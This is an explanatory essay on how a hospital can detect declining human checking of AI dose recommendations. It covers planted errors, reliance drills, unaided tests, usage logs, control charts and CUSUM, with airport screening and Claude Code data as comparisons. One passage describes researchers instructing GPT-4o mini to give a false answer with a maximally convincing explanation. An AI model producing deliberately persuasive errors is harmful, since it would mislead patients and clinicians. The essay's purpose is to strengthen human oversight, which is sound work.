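After Texas City, the Baker panel recommended that BP tie a significant part of its managers' pay to process safety. Hopkins supports this but warns that any measure with consequences gives people a reason to manage the measure instead of managing safety. If a company rewards managers for the number of people they train, the managers can shorten the course to train more people. They can do this without lying and may sincerely believe that they have done well.

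The hospital's 80% threshold has this weakness. Suppose the unit has only 133 hours a month for checking, which lets staff check 40% of recommendations at two minutes each. If they recognise 90% of the errors they check, they stop 36% of all errors. If the hospital then makes 80% a target, staff can meet it by spending one minute on each check, and the dashboard shows the target as met. But if hurried staff recognise only 45% of the errors they check, they still stop 36% of all errors (0.8 × 0.45). If they recognise fewer than that, patients are worse off than before the target.

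Hopkins advises companies to investigate a poor score before punishing anyone for it, because people may lack the time or staff to do the work. He would also judge senior managers on things they control. A personnel manager can't do much about leaks but can keep safety-critical jobs filled. By the same logic, the hospital should hold the unit's manager responsible for the 280 hours, and shouldn't pay nurses by how many charts they open.

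Failure rates are harder to manipulate in good conscience, because a manager would have to be dishonest to understate how many alarms failed a test. For the hospital, the closest equivalent is the share of known errors that staff miss, which rises when they hurry their checks.

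## Planted errors and unaided tests of whether people still catch mistakes

To learn what share of errors its staff miss, the hospital needs errors it already knows about. Real errors are hard to use because someone would have to re-examine a month's 10,000 recommendations to find about 100. The hospital could instead plant known errors among the AI's real recommendations and count how many its staff stop.

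Planting errors measures the catch rate (v × d) directly. Staff would catch 81% of planted errors in month 1 and 27% in month 24, and a fall that large would show up quickly. If the hospital planted ten errors and raised an alarm when staff caught five or fewer, the alarm would go off 97% of the time at the month-24 catch rate and about 3% of the time at the month-1 rate. With a planted error in one of every 1,000 recommendations, the unit would reach ten planted errors within a month.

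Smaller changes take longer to detect. The hospital had agreed to accept a catch rate as low as 72%. It would need about 130 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 81% to 72%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Planting that many would take 13 months at one per 1,000 recommendations, or about six weeks at one per 100.

Planted errors have to appear unannounced in ordinary work. If the hospital gave its nurses a classroom test and asked them to find the mistakes in 100 recommendations, they would check all 100, and the test would measure only the detection rate, d. In the unit's original decline, the classroom score would be 90% in both month 1 and month 24.

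### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors for more than 20 years. Their software, called threat image projection, occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the security officer reading the X-ray suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the software immediately shows her whether the item was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, her colleagues search the bag. The software records each fake as a hit or a miss.

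Airports typically insert fake threats into the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Real bombs are far too rare to show how well screeners find them, so airports use the fakes to measure this. The fakes are also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, by giving screeners something to find.

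Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation above average had 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners passed 79% of the 1,184 covert tests, so a screener with that higher hit rate would be expected to pass about 85%. The hit rate on fakes therefore helps predict who will catch real items, but it is a rough guide to any one person's ability. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

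Screeners also found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so an airport whose screeners catch 90% of fakes shouldn't assume they would catch 90% of real bombs. But some of this gap may come from the covert tests, because the airport's quality control team chose how hard to make them.

It took about 100 fakes per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable if a low score can affect someone's job, took between 357 and 728. With ten planted errors a month shared among 40 nurses, the hospital would need 33 years to give each nurse 100, so it can use the results to measure the unit but not to rank the nurses fairly.

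The average score on fakes rose over the four years. Screeners may have become better at finding weapons or learned to recognise the same images, and the data can't show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, which may have been too few.

Test results are also useless if nobody collects them. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some American airports had failed to report test data on their screeners for fiscal years 2009 to 2014, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required it. TSA officials also said they didn't systematically look for national trends in the results. GAO later recorded that the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

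### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed a similar test for people who use AI. They call a person over-reliant if she follows AI advice on a problem that she would solve better alone. A reliance drill secretly makes the AI's advice worse to see whether she still follows it. The proposal has five steps:

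1. Decide how to impair the AI. Where any mistake matters, as with a drug dose, a small one will do. Where speed matters too, managers have to judge how bad the advice must be before a person would do better without it. If they can't say, they can plant a range of mistakes and see which ones get through.
2. Assess the risk. Unannounced drills during real work are the most realistic and the most dangerous. A manager can secretly time them to avoid emergencies, or let some doctors suspend them. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment.
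3. Run the drill. Someone edits the AI's output by hand, or gives a language model a hidden instruction to make a mistake. People who spot the mistake and reject it pass.
4. Look for harm. The investigators confirm that nobody acted on the bad advice, repair any damage and explain the drill to the people involved.
5. Correct over-reliance. A person who fails first gets a warning, and after repeated failures a training course. If many people fail, the organisation changes how it uses the AI or stops using it.

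In the main example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails, and one draft in 1,000 contains a small medical mistake. During the drill, the software blocks all the doctors' outgoing emails and immediately tells a doctor if she tries to send a draft with a mistake.

Hunter and colleagues warn that planted errors could put patients at risk and make staff anxious that they could be tricked at any moment. Staff may also learn to distrust good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

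The drill also doesn't quite match its own definition of over-reliance. A doctor who overlooks a planted mistake would be over-reliant only if she would have got the answer right alone, and the drill can't establish whether she would have. A single failure is also weak evidence. A nurse as careful as the invented unit's staff were in month 1 would still miss 19% of planted errors, so the hospital would send her a warning after about one drill in five.

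Nobody appears to have published a trial of reliance drills, or an account of a workplace using them, since the proposal came out. Hunter and colleagues sketched a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. Some would work alone, some with an AI's help, and some with the same help plus one or two planted mistakes and feedback after each. This would show whether drills reduce over-reliance within an hour and whether they make people reject good advice. A hospital would still have to test for itself whether the effect lasts for months.

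### Testing people and AI together

Hospitals can also look for the problem before they buy an AI by testing how staff perform when the AI's output is right, mediocre or badly wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University call this Joint Activity Testing. They describe their largest study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

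The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about each patient on a ten-point scale. A good score meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. All participants could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results, and they worked under four conditions:

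- no help from the AI
- the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- notes from the AI highlighting relevant data
- both the estimate and the notes

When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other patients than they were without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse. A 100% loss means that a nurse is equally concerned about both groups on average, and a 120% loss means that she is more concerned about the patients who aren't emergencies.

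The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and participants went along with it when it was wrong. A hospital that tested the two separately might have expected each to cover for the other. The notes didn't help much, even when they highlighted data that contradicted the estimate. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the estimate, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

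An average would hide the harm done by bad advice. Suppose an AI improves nurses' judgement by 60% in 99 cases out of 100 and worsens it by 110% in the other. The average is still a 58% improvement, so the hospital needs to see the results for good and bad advice separately.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated records without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. Each was tested in one sitting, so the study can't show how people respond to a bad estimate after a year of good ones. A hospital could find out by repeating the test every year, but Morey, Rayo and Woods concede that their method is slow and expensive and requires expertise. They are building software to make it easier. A few years earlier, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found little research or guidance on testing people and AI at the limits of what the AI can do.

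### Working with the AI switched off

A joint test includes some work without AI, for comparison. This unaided work also shows whether staff could manage in an outage, and whether they miss the AI's errors because they don't check or because they no longer know the answer.

A baseline from before the AI arrived can mislead if the mix of patients later changes, as it may have at the Polish colonoscopy centres. A set of test cases of known difficulty avoids that problem. A hospital that has already adopted the AI can start measuring now, but it will never know how much skill its staff had already lost.

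The invented hospital described earlier set an alarm for unaided scores more than five points below the old level. Suppose its nurses used to get 90% of test cases right. To detect a fall to 85%, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before, the hospital would need about 250 cases if it knew the old score exactly. If it had to estimate the old score from an earlier test, it would need about 540 cases in each test. Each of 40 nurses would then do 13 or 14 cases, and at five minutes a case, each test would take 45 hours of staff time. That is reasonable once a quarter but hard to justify every week.

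There is little evidence on how often to test. The possible decline in Poland appeared within about three months, so quarterly tests are a reasonable starting point. The hospital should give little notice, because nurses who practise in the week before a test will do better than they would in a sudden outage.

Testing staff on past cases with known answers puts no patient at risk, but it shows only what they can do when they concentrate on a test. To see how they perform on a real ward, the hospital could hide the AI's recommendation for a small random sample of patients and let the nurse decide. The software would then compare the nurse's decision with the AI's before anyone gives the drug, and a pharmacist would settle any disagreement. This comparison still protects the patient, although a nurse who knows about it may try less hard. The nurse also gets practice, which matters because the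 University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* includes training and exposure for clinicians among its examples of what a safe medical AI requires.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter test, part of an exam being designed for people who use AI at work. After candidates hand in their work, the examiners switch off the AI and ask them short questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the candidate's own work, even if that work is wrong, because the examiners mark the work separately. When researchers asked programming students similar questions, about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. A head nurse could similarly ask a nurse why a patient is on 40 milligrams. The answer would show whether the nurse had looked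 at the recommendation, but not whether she could have worked out the dose herself.

Staff can also cheat on an unaided test by putting the case into a chatbot on their phones. Peh and colleagues face a similar problem, since their candidates may use AI for most of the exam. Before using a question, they run it through the AI many times to see how often its unedited answer would pass. They point out that this takes more attempts than people expect, because an AI that fails ten times out of ten could still have a 26% chance of passing, and it takes 29 straight failures to show that the chance is below 10%. In their grading tests, only one in 155 simulated candidates who copied the AI reached the passing standard. This is evidence that copying rarely works, but they still have to show that a high score predicts good work on the job.

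### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, a hospital will overestimate how well its staff catch mistakes. Airport screeners have complained that some of the fake threats added to their X-ray images look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight.

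Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 of these images. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Fakes at odd angles were easier to find, but fakes that passed through other objects were not. The effect on the overall score was small; without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The researchers suggest projecting fakes into moderately full bags, where flaws are rarer, but they base this on existing images and have not reported a trial in live screening.

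With AI advice, planted errors could also be too hard to catch. To show how a language model can produce its own mistakes, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to give a false answer and make its explanation as convincing as possible. The model attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition and gave a fluent explanation. A model told to mislead may produce more persuasive errors than one that is simply wrong. If so, a low catch rate would make staff seem worse at catching mistakes than they are.

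One safeguard is to reuse mistakes that the hospital's own AI has made, with the details changed to fit new patients. A pharmacist would find some by auditing a random sample of recommendations. The audit would also show what share of real errors staff stop, which the hospital could compare with the share of planted errors they stop. Airports do something similar with covert tests, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI advice. The hospital would need to refresh the collection after every major update, because the new version may make different mistakes. For a similar reason, Peh and colleagues recheck all their exam questions when the model changes.

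### How staff respond to being tested

People who expect a test check more carefully. If the tests come in bursts, the hospital learns how well staff catch errors during those periods but not during the rest of the year. If planted errors arrive at random throughout the year, staff can't tell which recommendation is a test, and any extra care they take also protects real patients. Airports already work this way, and the screeners in the European study knew that the software was monitoring them. The catch rate under random testing would still describe a unit that has planted errors, and might fall if the hospital stopped planting them.

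Constant testing can, however, lead people to dismiss real threats and errors. If the only bombs a screener ever sees are fakes, she may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that the item isn't one of its fakes. Buser and colleagues give this as a reason to keep running covert tests with real objects. In the hospital, a nurse might question a dose, learn that it isn't a planted error, and conclude that it is right. The software should therefore send every questioned dose to a pharmacist, whether or not the hospital planted it.

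Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. Hunter and colleagues recommend watching morale, explaining the purpose after each drill and keeping the early consequences mild. The hospital could go further by telling staff in advance that it plants errors and reporting results only for the whole unit. Reporting this way would lose little, since the hospital doesn't have enough planted errors to judge individuals anyway. Airports are stricter. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. No hospital has reported trying the gentler approach, so we don't know whether nurses would accept it.

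Overcorrection is better documented. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. One planted error per 1,000 recommendations should have a much weaker effect, but a nurse may remember a warning for a long time.

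A hospital that counts only the errors staff catch would mistake overcorrection for success, since a nurse who rejects everything catches every error. Peh and colleagues borrow a measure from signal detection theory that takes both kinds of mistake into account:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong items that the person rejects, F is the share of correct items that she rejects, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. (This d′ is unrelated to the detection rate d.) A nurse who rejects 90% of wrong recommendations scores 2.9 if she also rejects 5% of correct ones, but 1.3 if she rejects 50% of correct ones. The European airport couldn't calculate this, because screeners reject many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of water. The hospital would have the same difficulty and would need a pharmacist to review a sample of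 rejections to find the mistaken ones.

### Planted errors that escape

In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray machine. It was a test image, but the software failed to respond when she pressed the button that should have identified it as one. She correctly called her supervisor. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late, as AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports.

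A planted error that nobody questions is a greater risk to the hospital. If it plants 100 errors a month when the catch rate has fallen to 27%, staff will accept 73 of them. Without further protection, this would double the number of wrong recommendations that reach patients. The software therefore has to reveal the error and block the order as soon as a nurse accepts it. If the block failed once in 100 times, fewer than one planted error a month would get through. At the unit's usual rate of harm, this would injure one additional patient in about 230 years.

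The hospital would be taking a very small risk to learn about a much larger one. But the patients haven't agreed to it, and a family would probably see a difference between an AI's mistake and one the hospital inserted on purpose. Blocking the order also doesn't help if a nurse reads the wrong dose aloud to a doctor, so someone should check each affected patient's chart afterwards.

Hospitals can avoid the danger completely by testing away from real patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial on AI tools for managing patients' messages, recommends an isolated platform for early testing because mistakes in a live record system could harm patients. Staff would know that the patients weren't real, so the test would measure whether they can recognise an error more than whether they would have looked for one. A sensible compromise is to plant errors on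 live wards only for drugs where a wrong dose would do little damage, and to test opioids and infants' doses on the isolated platform. Nurses probably check the dangerous drugs more carefully, so the live results would tend to understate how well they catch the worst mistakes.

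## Following everyday use over time, and telling slow change from chance

Planted errors show directly how many mistakes staff catch, but they take effort to prepare and carry some risk. Records of ordinary work take almost no extra effort to collect. The hospital's software probably already stores which recommendations nurses accepted, how long they took and which screens they opened. The hospital could also ask staff questions or send someone to watch them. All these measures can mislead, and all of them vary by chance.

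| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and override rates | How often staff follow the AI | Whether they were right to |
| Time before accepting | That some acceptances were too quick to include a real check | That the slower ones did include one |
| Sources opened | That nobody opened the patient's chart | That whoever opened it compared it with the dose |
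| Trust questionnaires | Whether people's opinion of the AI is changing | Whether they check its output |
| Workload scales | How demanding the work feels | How staff would cope with an emergency |
| Workload probes | Whether people have attention to spare at that moment | Whether they would spend it on checking |
| Trained observers | What people do, including things no software records | What they do when nobody is watching |

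### Acceptance and override rates

Users may override an AI less often because it has improved or because they have become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish these causes using 11,429 reviews of AI-written code on GitHub. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

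Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best. They argue that reviewers who had sensibly come to trust the AI would approve more but inspect just as closely. That seems wrong, because it is also sensible to inspect less when errors become rarer, and better code leaves less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If better AI were the cause, approvals should have tracked the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule out real improvement.

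An independent measure of quality helps explain changes in how much AI output people keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to let a tool log their work with coding agents. In sessions where the AI wrote virtually all the code that developers saved to the project, they kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% where they shared the writing. This could reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the first group of sessions and 0.15 in the second. The projects may have differed in other ways, but greater security does not explain why developers kept more of the AI's code.

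Acceptance rates also leave out cases where the AI flags nothing. *MDEF-AI* gives the example of a system that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When the system flags nothing, a radiologist may be reassured and look less carefully, but she has no recommendation to accept or override. If she misses a nodule, the record shows a human error with no sign that the AI contributed. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure how often it happens. A hospital could test it by hiding the AI's alert on a few past scans with known nodules and counting how often radiologists find them.

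### Time spent and sources opened

Short response times are more informative than long ones. A nurse who accepts a dose after four seconds hasn't checked it properly if a proper check takes two minutes, unless she worked out the dose beforehand. If she accepts it after ten minutes, she may have been answering a patient's call. The reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their early reviews and 13.5 hours in their late ones, probably because the code waited longer in a queue, not because the reviewers had become more thorough.

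Records of which sources people opened have a similar weakness. *Looks Fine to Me* reconstructs, step by step, what participants did in 71 attempts at tasks where the AI's work contained a defect that the AI didn't mention. In a task about refunds, a participant had to notice that the code didn't match the requirements, get it corrected and then test the new version. Some participants saw evidence that revealed the defect but still didn't deal with it. Participants did better in the second round, so oversight can improve with practice.

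### Asking people and watching them

Trust questionnaires are easy to repeat, but researchers disagree about what they measure. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis that compiled more than 300 definitions of trust. In some, trust is a belief; in others, it is a feeling, a willingness or the act of relying on something. If a hospital changes its questionnaire, measured trust may therefore change only because the wording did. Questions that stay the same can still be useful. In the heart-sound experiment, average trust fell even though most participants didn't report that the AI had got worse.

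NASA's Task Load Index, a common workload scale, asks people to rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A single overall score can hide a change in the kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of 203 developers said coding agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

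A workload probe measures spare capacity more directly by giving someone a small extra task while she works, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If her responses become slower over several months, she probably has less attention to spare. The probe adds to her work, so a hospital should use it briefly and away from emergencies.

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, an airline has a trained observer sit in the cockpit on routine flights and note the hazards the crew meets, the mistakes they make and how they recover. Pilots agree to take part, and the airline keeps their names out of the records and doesn't use the results for discipline. A hospital observer could similarly see whether a nurse who opens a chart reads it. To estimate a checking rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, observers would need to watch nurses handle about 250 recommendations. The invented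 unit gets that many in a day, but the observers should spread their visits over different nurses and shifts. People tend to be more careful when somebody is watching, so the audit would probably overestimate checking. If it overestimates by about the same amount each year, it can still reveal a decline.

### Anthropic's study of experienced users

Usage logs can cover far more people than any observer could follow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Much of the study concerns Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it is working.

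People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, from when it starts until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons people interrupted give this interpretation some support. The most common, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information.

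The less reassuring explanation is that interruptions have partly replaced refusals. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, but someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Interruptions could then rise even if users were paying less attention overall.

This switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If experience changed nothing except how often people used automatic approval, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with it on and only 1% with it off:

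- New users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- Experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

Such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced users were probably doing something else differently. Anthropic suggests they may have been watching more closely or giving Claude harder tasks that needed more input. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to carry on alone.

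The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who used Claude that heavily might have been more willing to trust it on their first day.

Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It treats this decline as a good sign, and the rise in interruptions among its customers as evidence of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, but if so, we can learn little about oversight from the number of interventions unless we also know how often the AI was wrong.

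A median can also hide change at the extremes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded) nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. In separate data from software that other companies had built on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Claude made these judgements from the logs, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

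Independent data only partly match Anthropic's. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted Claude Code in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the AI wrote, with no trend over several months. Interruptions could still rise with experience, because new users kept joining. They also found that users corrected or rejected Claude's work after about 46% of prompts, so these developers were not passive.

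Neither study shows how many mistakes users missed. Step-by-step approval may not have caught many. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands planted among permission requests, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. People who turn on automatic approval may therefore be giving up little protection. Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, but the result fits the laboratory work on how people miss rare problems.

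Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. A nurse can't try a dose on a patient and then undo it, so letting the AI act and stepping in later would be much more dangerous on the hospital unit than in most programming.

### Testing AI over repeated use

Developers get logs of real use only after a product is on sale. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that developers should also test for effects that build up with repeated use. Most safety tests judge a model's answer to a single prompt. They can detect toxic language or a factual error, but not a change in the user. The paper's example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every answer might pass a safety test while the student gradually becomes dependent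 on the companion.

They also object that standard tests treat all users as alike and measure what a model can do rather than its effect on people. They propose that researchers choose realistic situations, state how a particular AI behaviour might affect someone, and then measure that effect during and after use. For example, researchers might count how often people revise the AI's work, and later check whether those people follow its advice.

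Each way of running such a test has drawbacks. Chat logs are realistic and plentiful, but companies rarely share them, and it is hard to tell from them what caused a change. Experiments with volunteers can identify causes but are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap but may not behave like real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues hope that once an experiment links a model behaviour to a harm, developers can look for that behaviour with a quick single-answer test. This seems less promising for a decline in checking, which can come from a long run of good answers.

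Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, show why the length of a study matters. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

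After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The sadness people felt when conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. A one-session test would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warmer versions and missed their growing attachment to them.

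The increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may reflect the study ending. The study also measured feelings about a companion, which could change very differently from how often a nurse checks doses. Its design would still transfer well, because random assignment lets researchers identify what caused a difference, and the single-conversation group helps separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of a month passing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for 28 days without a group that used no chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether the overall fall in loneliness came from the chatbot or the season.

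### Control charts

A hospital that follows any of these measures will see it change every month and has to decide which changes deserve attention. Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer for the Bell telephone system, invented the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s. The chart shows a measurement over time, with a line at its usual level and limits that the measurement should rarely cross by chance.

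Planted errors make a good example because the hospital knows the right answer in each case. Suppose the invented unit plants 50 errors a month, or one in every 200 recommendations. In month 1, staff catch 81% of errors.

1. Find the usual level. On average, staff catch 50 × 0.81 = 40.5 planted errors a month.
2. Find how much the count varies by chance. If each error has the same chance of being caught, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.81 × 0.19) = 2.8.
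3. Set the limit. The usual choice is three standard deviations, or "three sigma", below the average: 40.5 − 3 × 2.77 = 32.2.
4. Plot each month's count and investigate if it falls below the limit, which here means 32 or fewer.

In the unit's two-year decline, checking falls by about 2.6 percentage points a month, so each month staff catch about 1.17 fewer planted errors than the month before. The expected number caught is 32.3 in month 8, just above the limit, and 31.1 in month 9, just below it.

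Actual counts will vary around these averages. One unlucky month is enough to trigger the alarm, and the chance that this happens by month 7 is about two in three.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A control chart of this kind judges each month separately. If staff catch 37 errors, then 36, then 37, no single count is alarming, but three low months in a row are more suspicious than one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the shortfalls.

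For each month, the hospital calculates how far the count falls below the baseline, in standard deviations:

z = (40.5 − errors caught) / 2.77

It then updates the total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

The allowance of 0.5 stops small shortfalls from accumulating when nothing has changed. The total can't go below zero, so a few very good months can't hide a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total passes 5 standard deviations.

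| Month | Checking rate | Expected errors caught | Shortfall (z) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40.5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 87% | 39.3 | 0.42 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 85% | 38.2 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 82% | 37.0 | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 80% | 35.8 | 1.69 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 77% | 34.6 | 2.12 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 74% | 33.5 | 2.54 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 72% | 32.3 | 2.96 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 69% | 31.1 | 3.39 | 11.3 |

In month 4, for example, the total is 0.3 + 1.27 − 0.5 = 1.1. On the expected path it passes 5 in month 7, two months before the expected count crosses the three-sigma limit. The expected number of harms from the start through month 7 is 0.09, so there is a 91% chance that no patient has been hurt by then. The CUSUM total was last at zero in month 2, which gives a rough date for when the trouble began.

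The CUSUM's advantage is larger with less data. If the hospital planted only ten errors a month, the expected CUSUM would pass its limit in month 11, while the expected count would not cross the three-sigma limit until month 17.

The CUSUM's advantage over the three-sigma chart is larger for small, lasting changes than for sudden, large ones. If the catch rate fell from 81% to 76.5% and stayed there, with 50 errors a month, the CUSUM would take about 14 months on average to raise an alarm and the three-sigma chart about 31. If staff suddenly caught only 20 of the 50 errors in a month, both would raise an alarm immediately.

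### False alarms and baselines

If nothing changes, the three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once every 23 years, and the CUSUM roughly once every 50. These rates are low for one chart, but a hospital with 20 units, each with its own three-sigma chart, would get a false alarm about every 14 months. Charts for override rates, checking times and workload would add more false alarms.

The hospital could use a stricter limit to get earlier warnings. At two standard deviations, the expected count crosses the limit in month 6, but there is a false alarm about every four years. This may be a good trade if an alarm only means that the head nurse spends an afternoon finding out what happened, but probably not if it means that the hospital switches off the AI.

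These figures assume that the hospital knows the baseline exactly. If it instead estimates the baseline from 150 planted errors over the first three months, the estimate could easily be 1.6 errors a month too high. The CUSUM would then record a small shortfall nearly every month, and false alarms would occur about every two years instead of every 50. If the estimate were too low, the chart would take longer to detect a real decline.

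Recalculating the baseline from recent months would be worse still, because the baseline would fall along with checking.

### New versions and different patients

The hospital sometimes has a good reason to change a fixed baseline. After the supplier updates the AI, the AI's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot, so the old catch rate may no longer be a fair comparison. But if updates came every six months, and the hospital reset the baseline to the current level and the CUSUM to zero each time, the expected path would never trigger an alarm. The CUSUM would reach about 3.9 before being reset, even as checking fell from 90% to 30% over two years.

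To avoid this, the hospital could keep using some of the same kinds of planted error before and after each update. If staff catch fewer of the familiar errors too, the update is probably not the only explanation. The hospital should also keep the original baseline on the chart to show how much the unit has changed since it started using the AI.

A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose staff catch 90% of planted errors involving high-risk drugs and 75% of the rest. If 40% of planted errors involve high-risk drugs, the overall catch rate is 81%. If that share falls to 10%, the rate falls to 76.5% even though nobody has become less careful. The hospital can prevent this by planting the same mix every month.

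Users determine which cases appear in a usage log, and the mix can change quickly. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while data analysis and writing roughly doubled. A rise or fall in interruptions over those months could partly reflect this shift in the kinds of work. Charting each kind separately would help, but each chart would have less data and take longer to show a change.

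### Employee privacy

A log that shows whether a unit is checking less can also show which nurse takes the longest breaks. If staff think managers will use it this way, they may open charts they don't read or leave the software idle to make their checks look longer. The log then becomes unpleasant to work under and less useful for safety.

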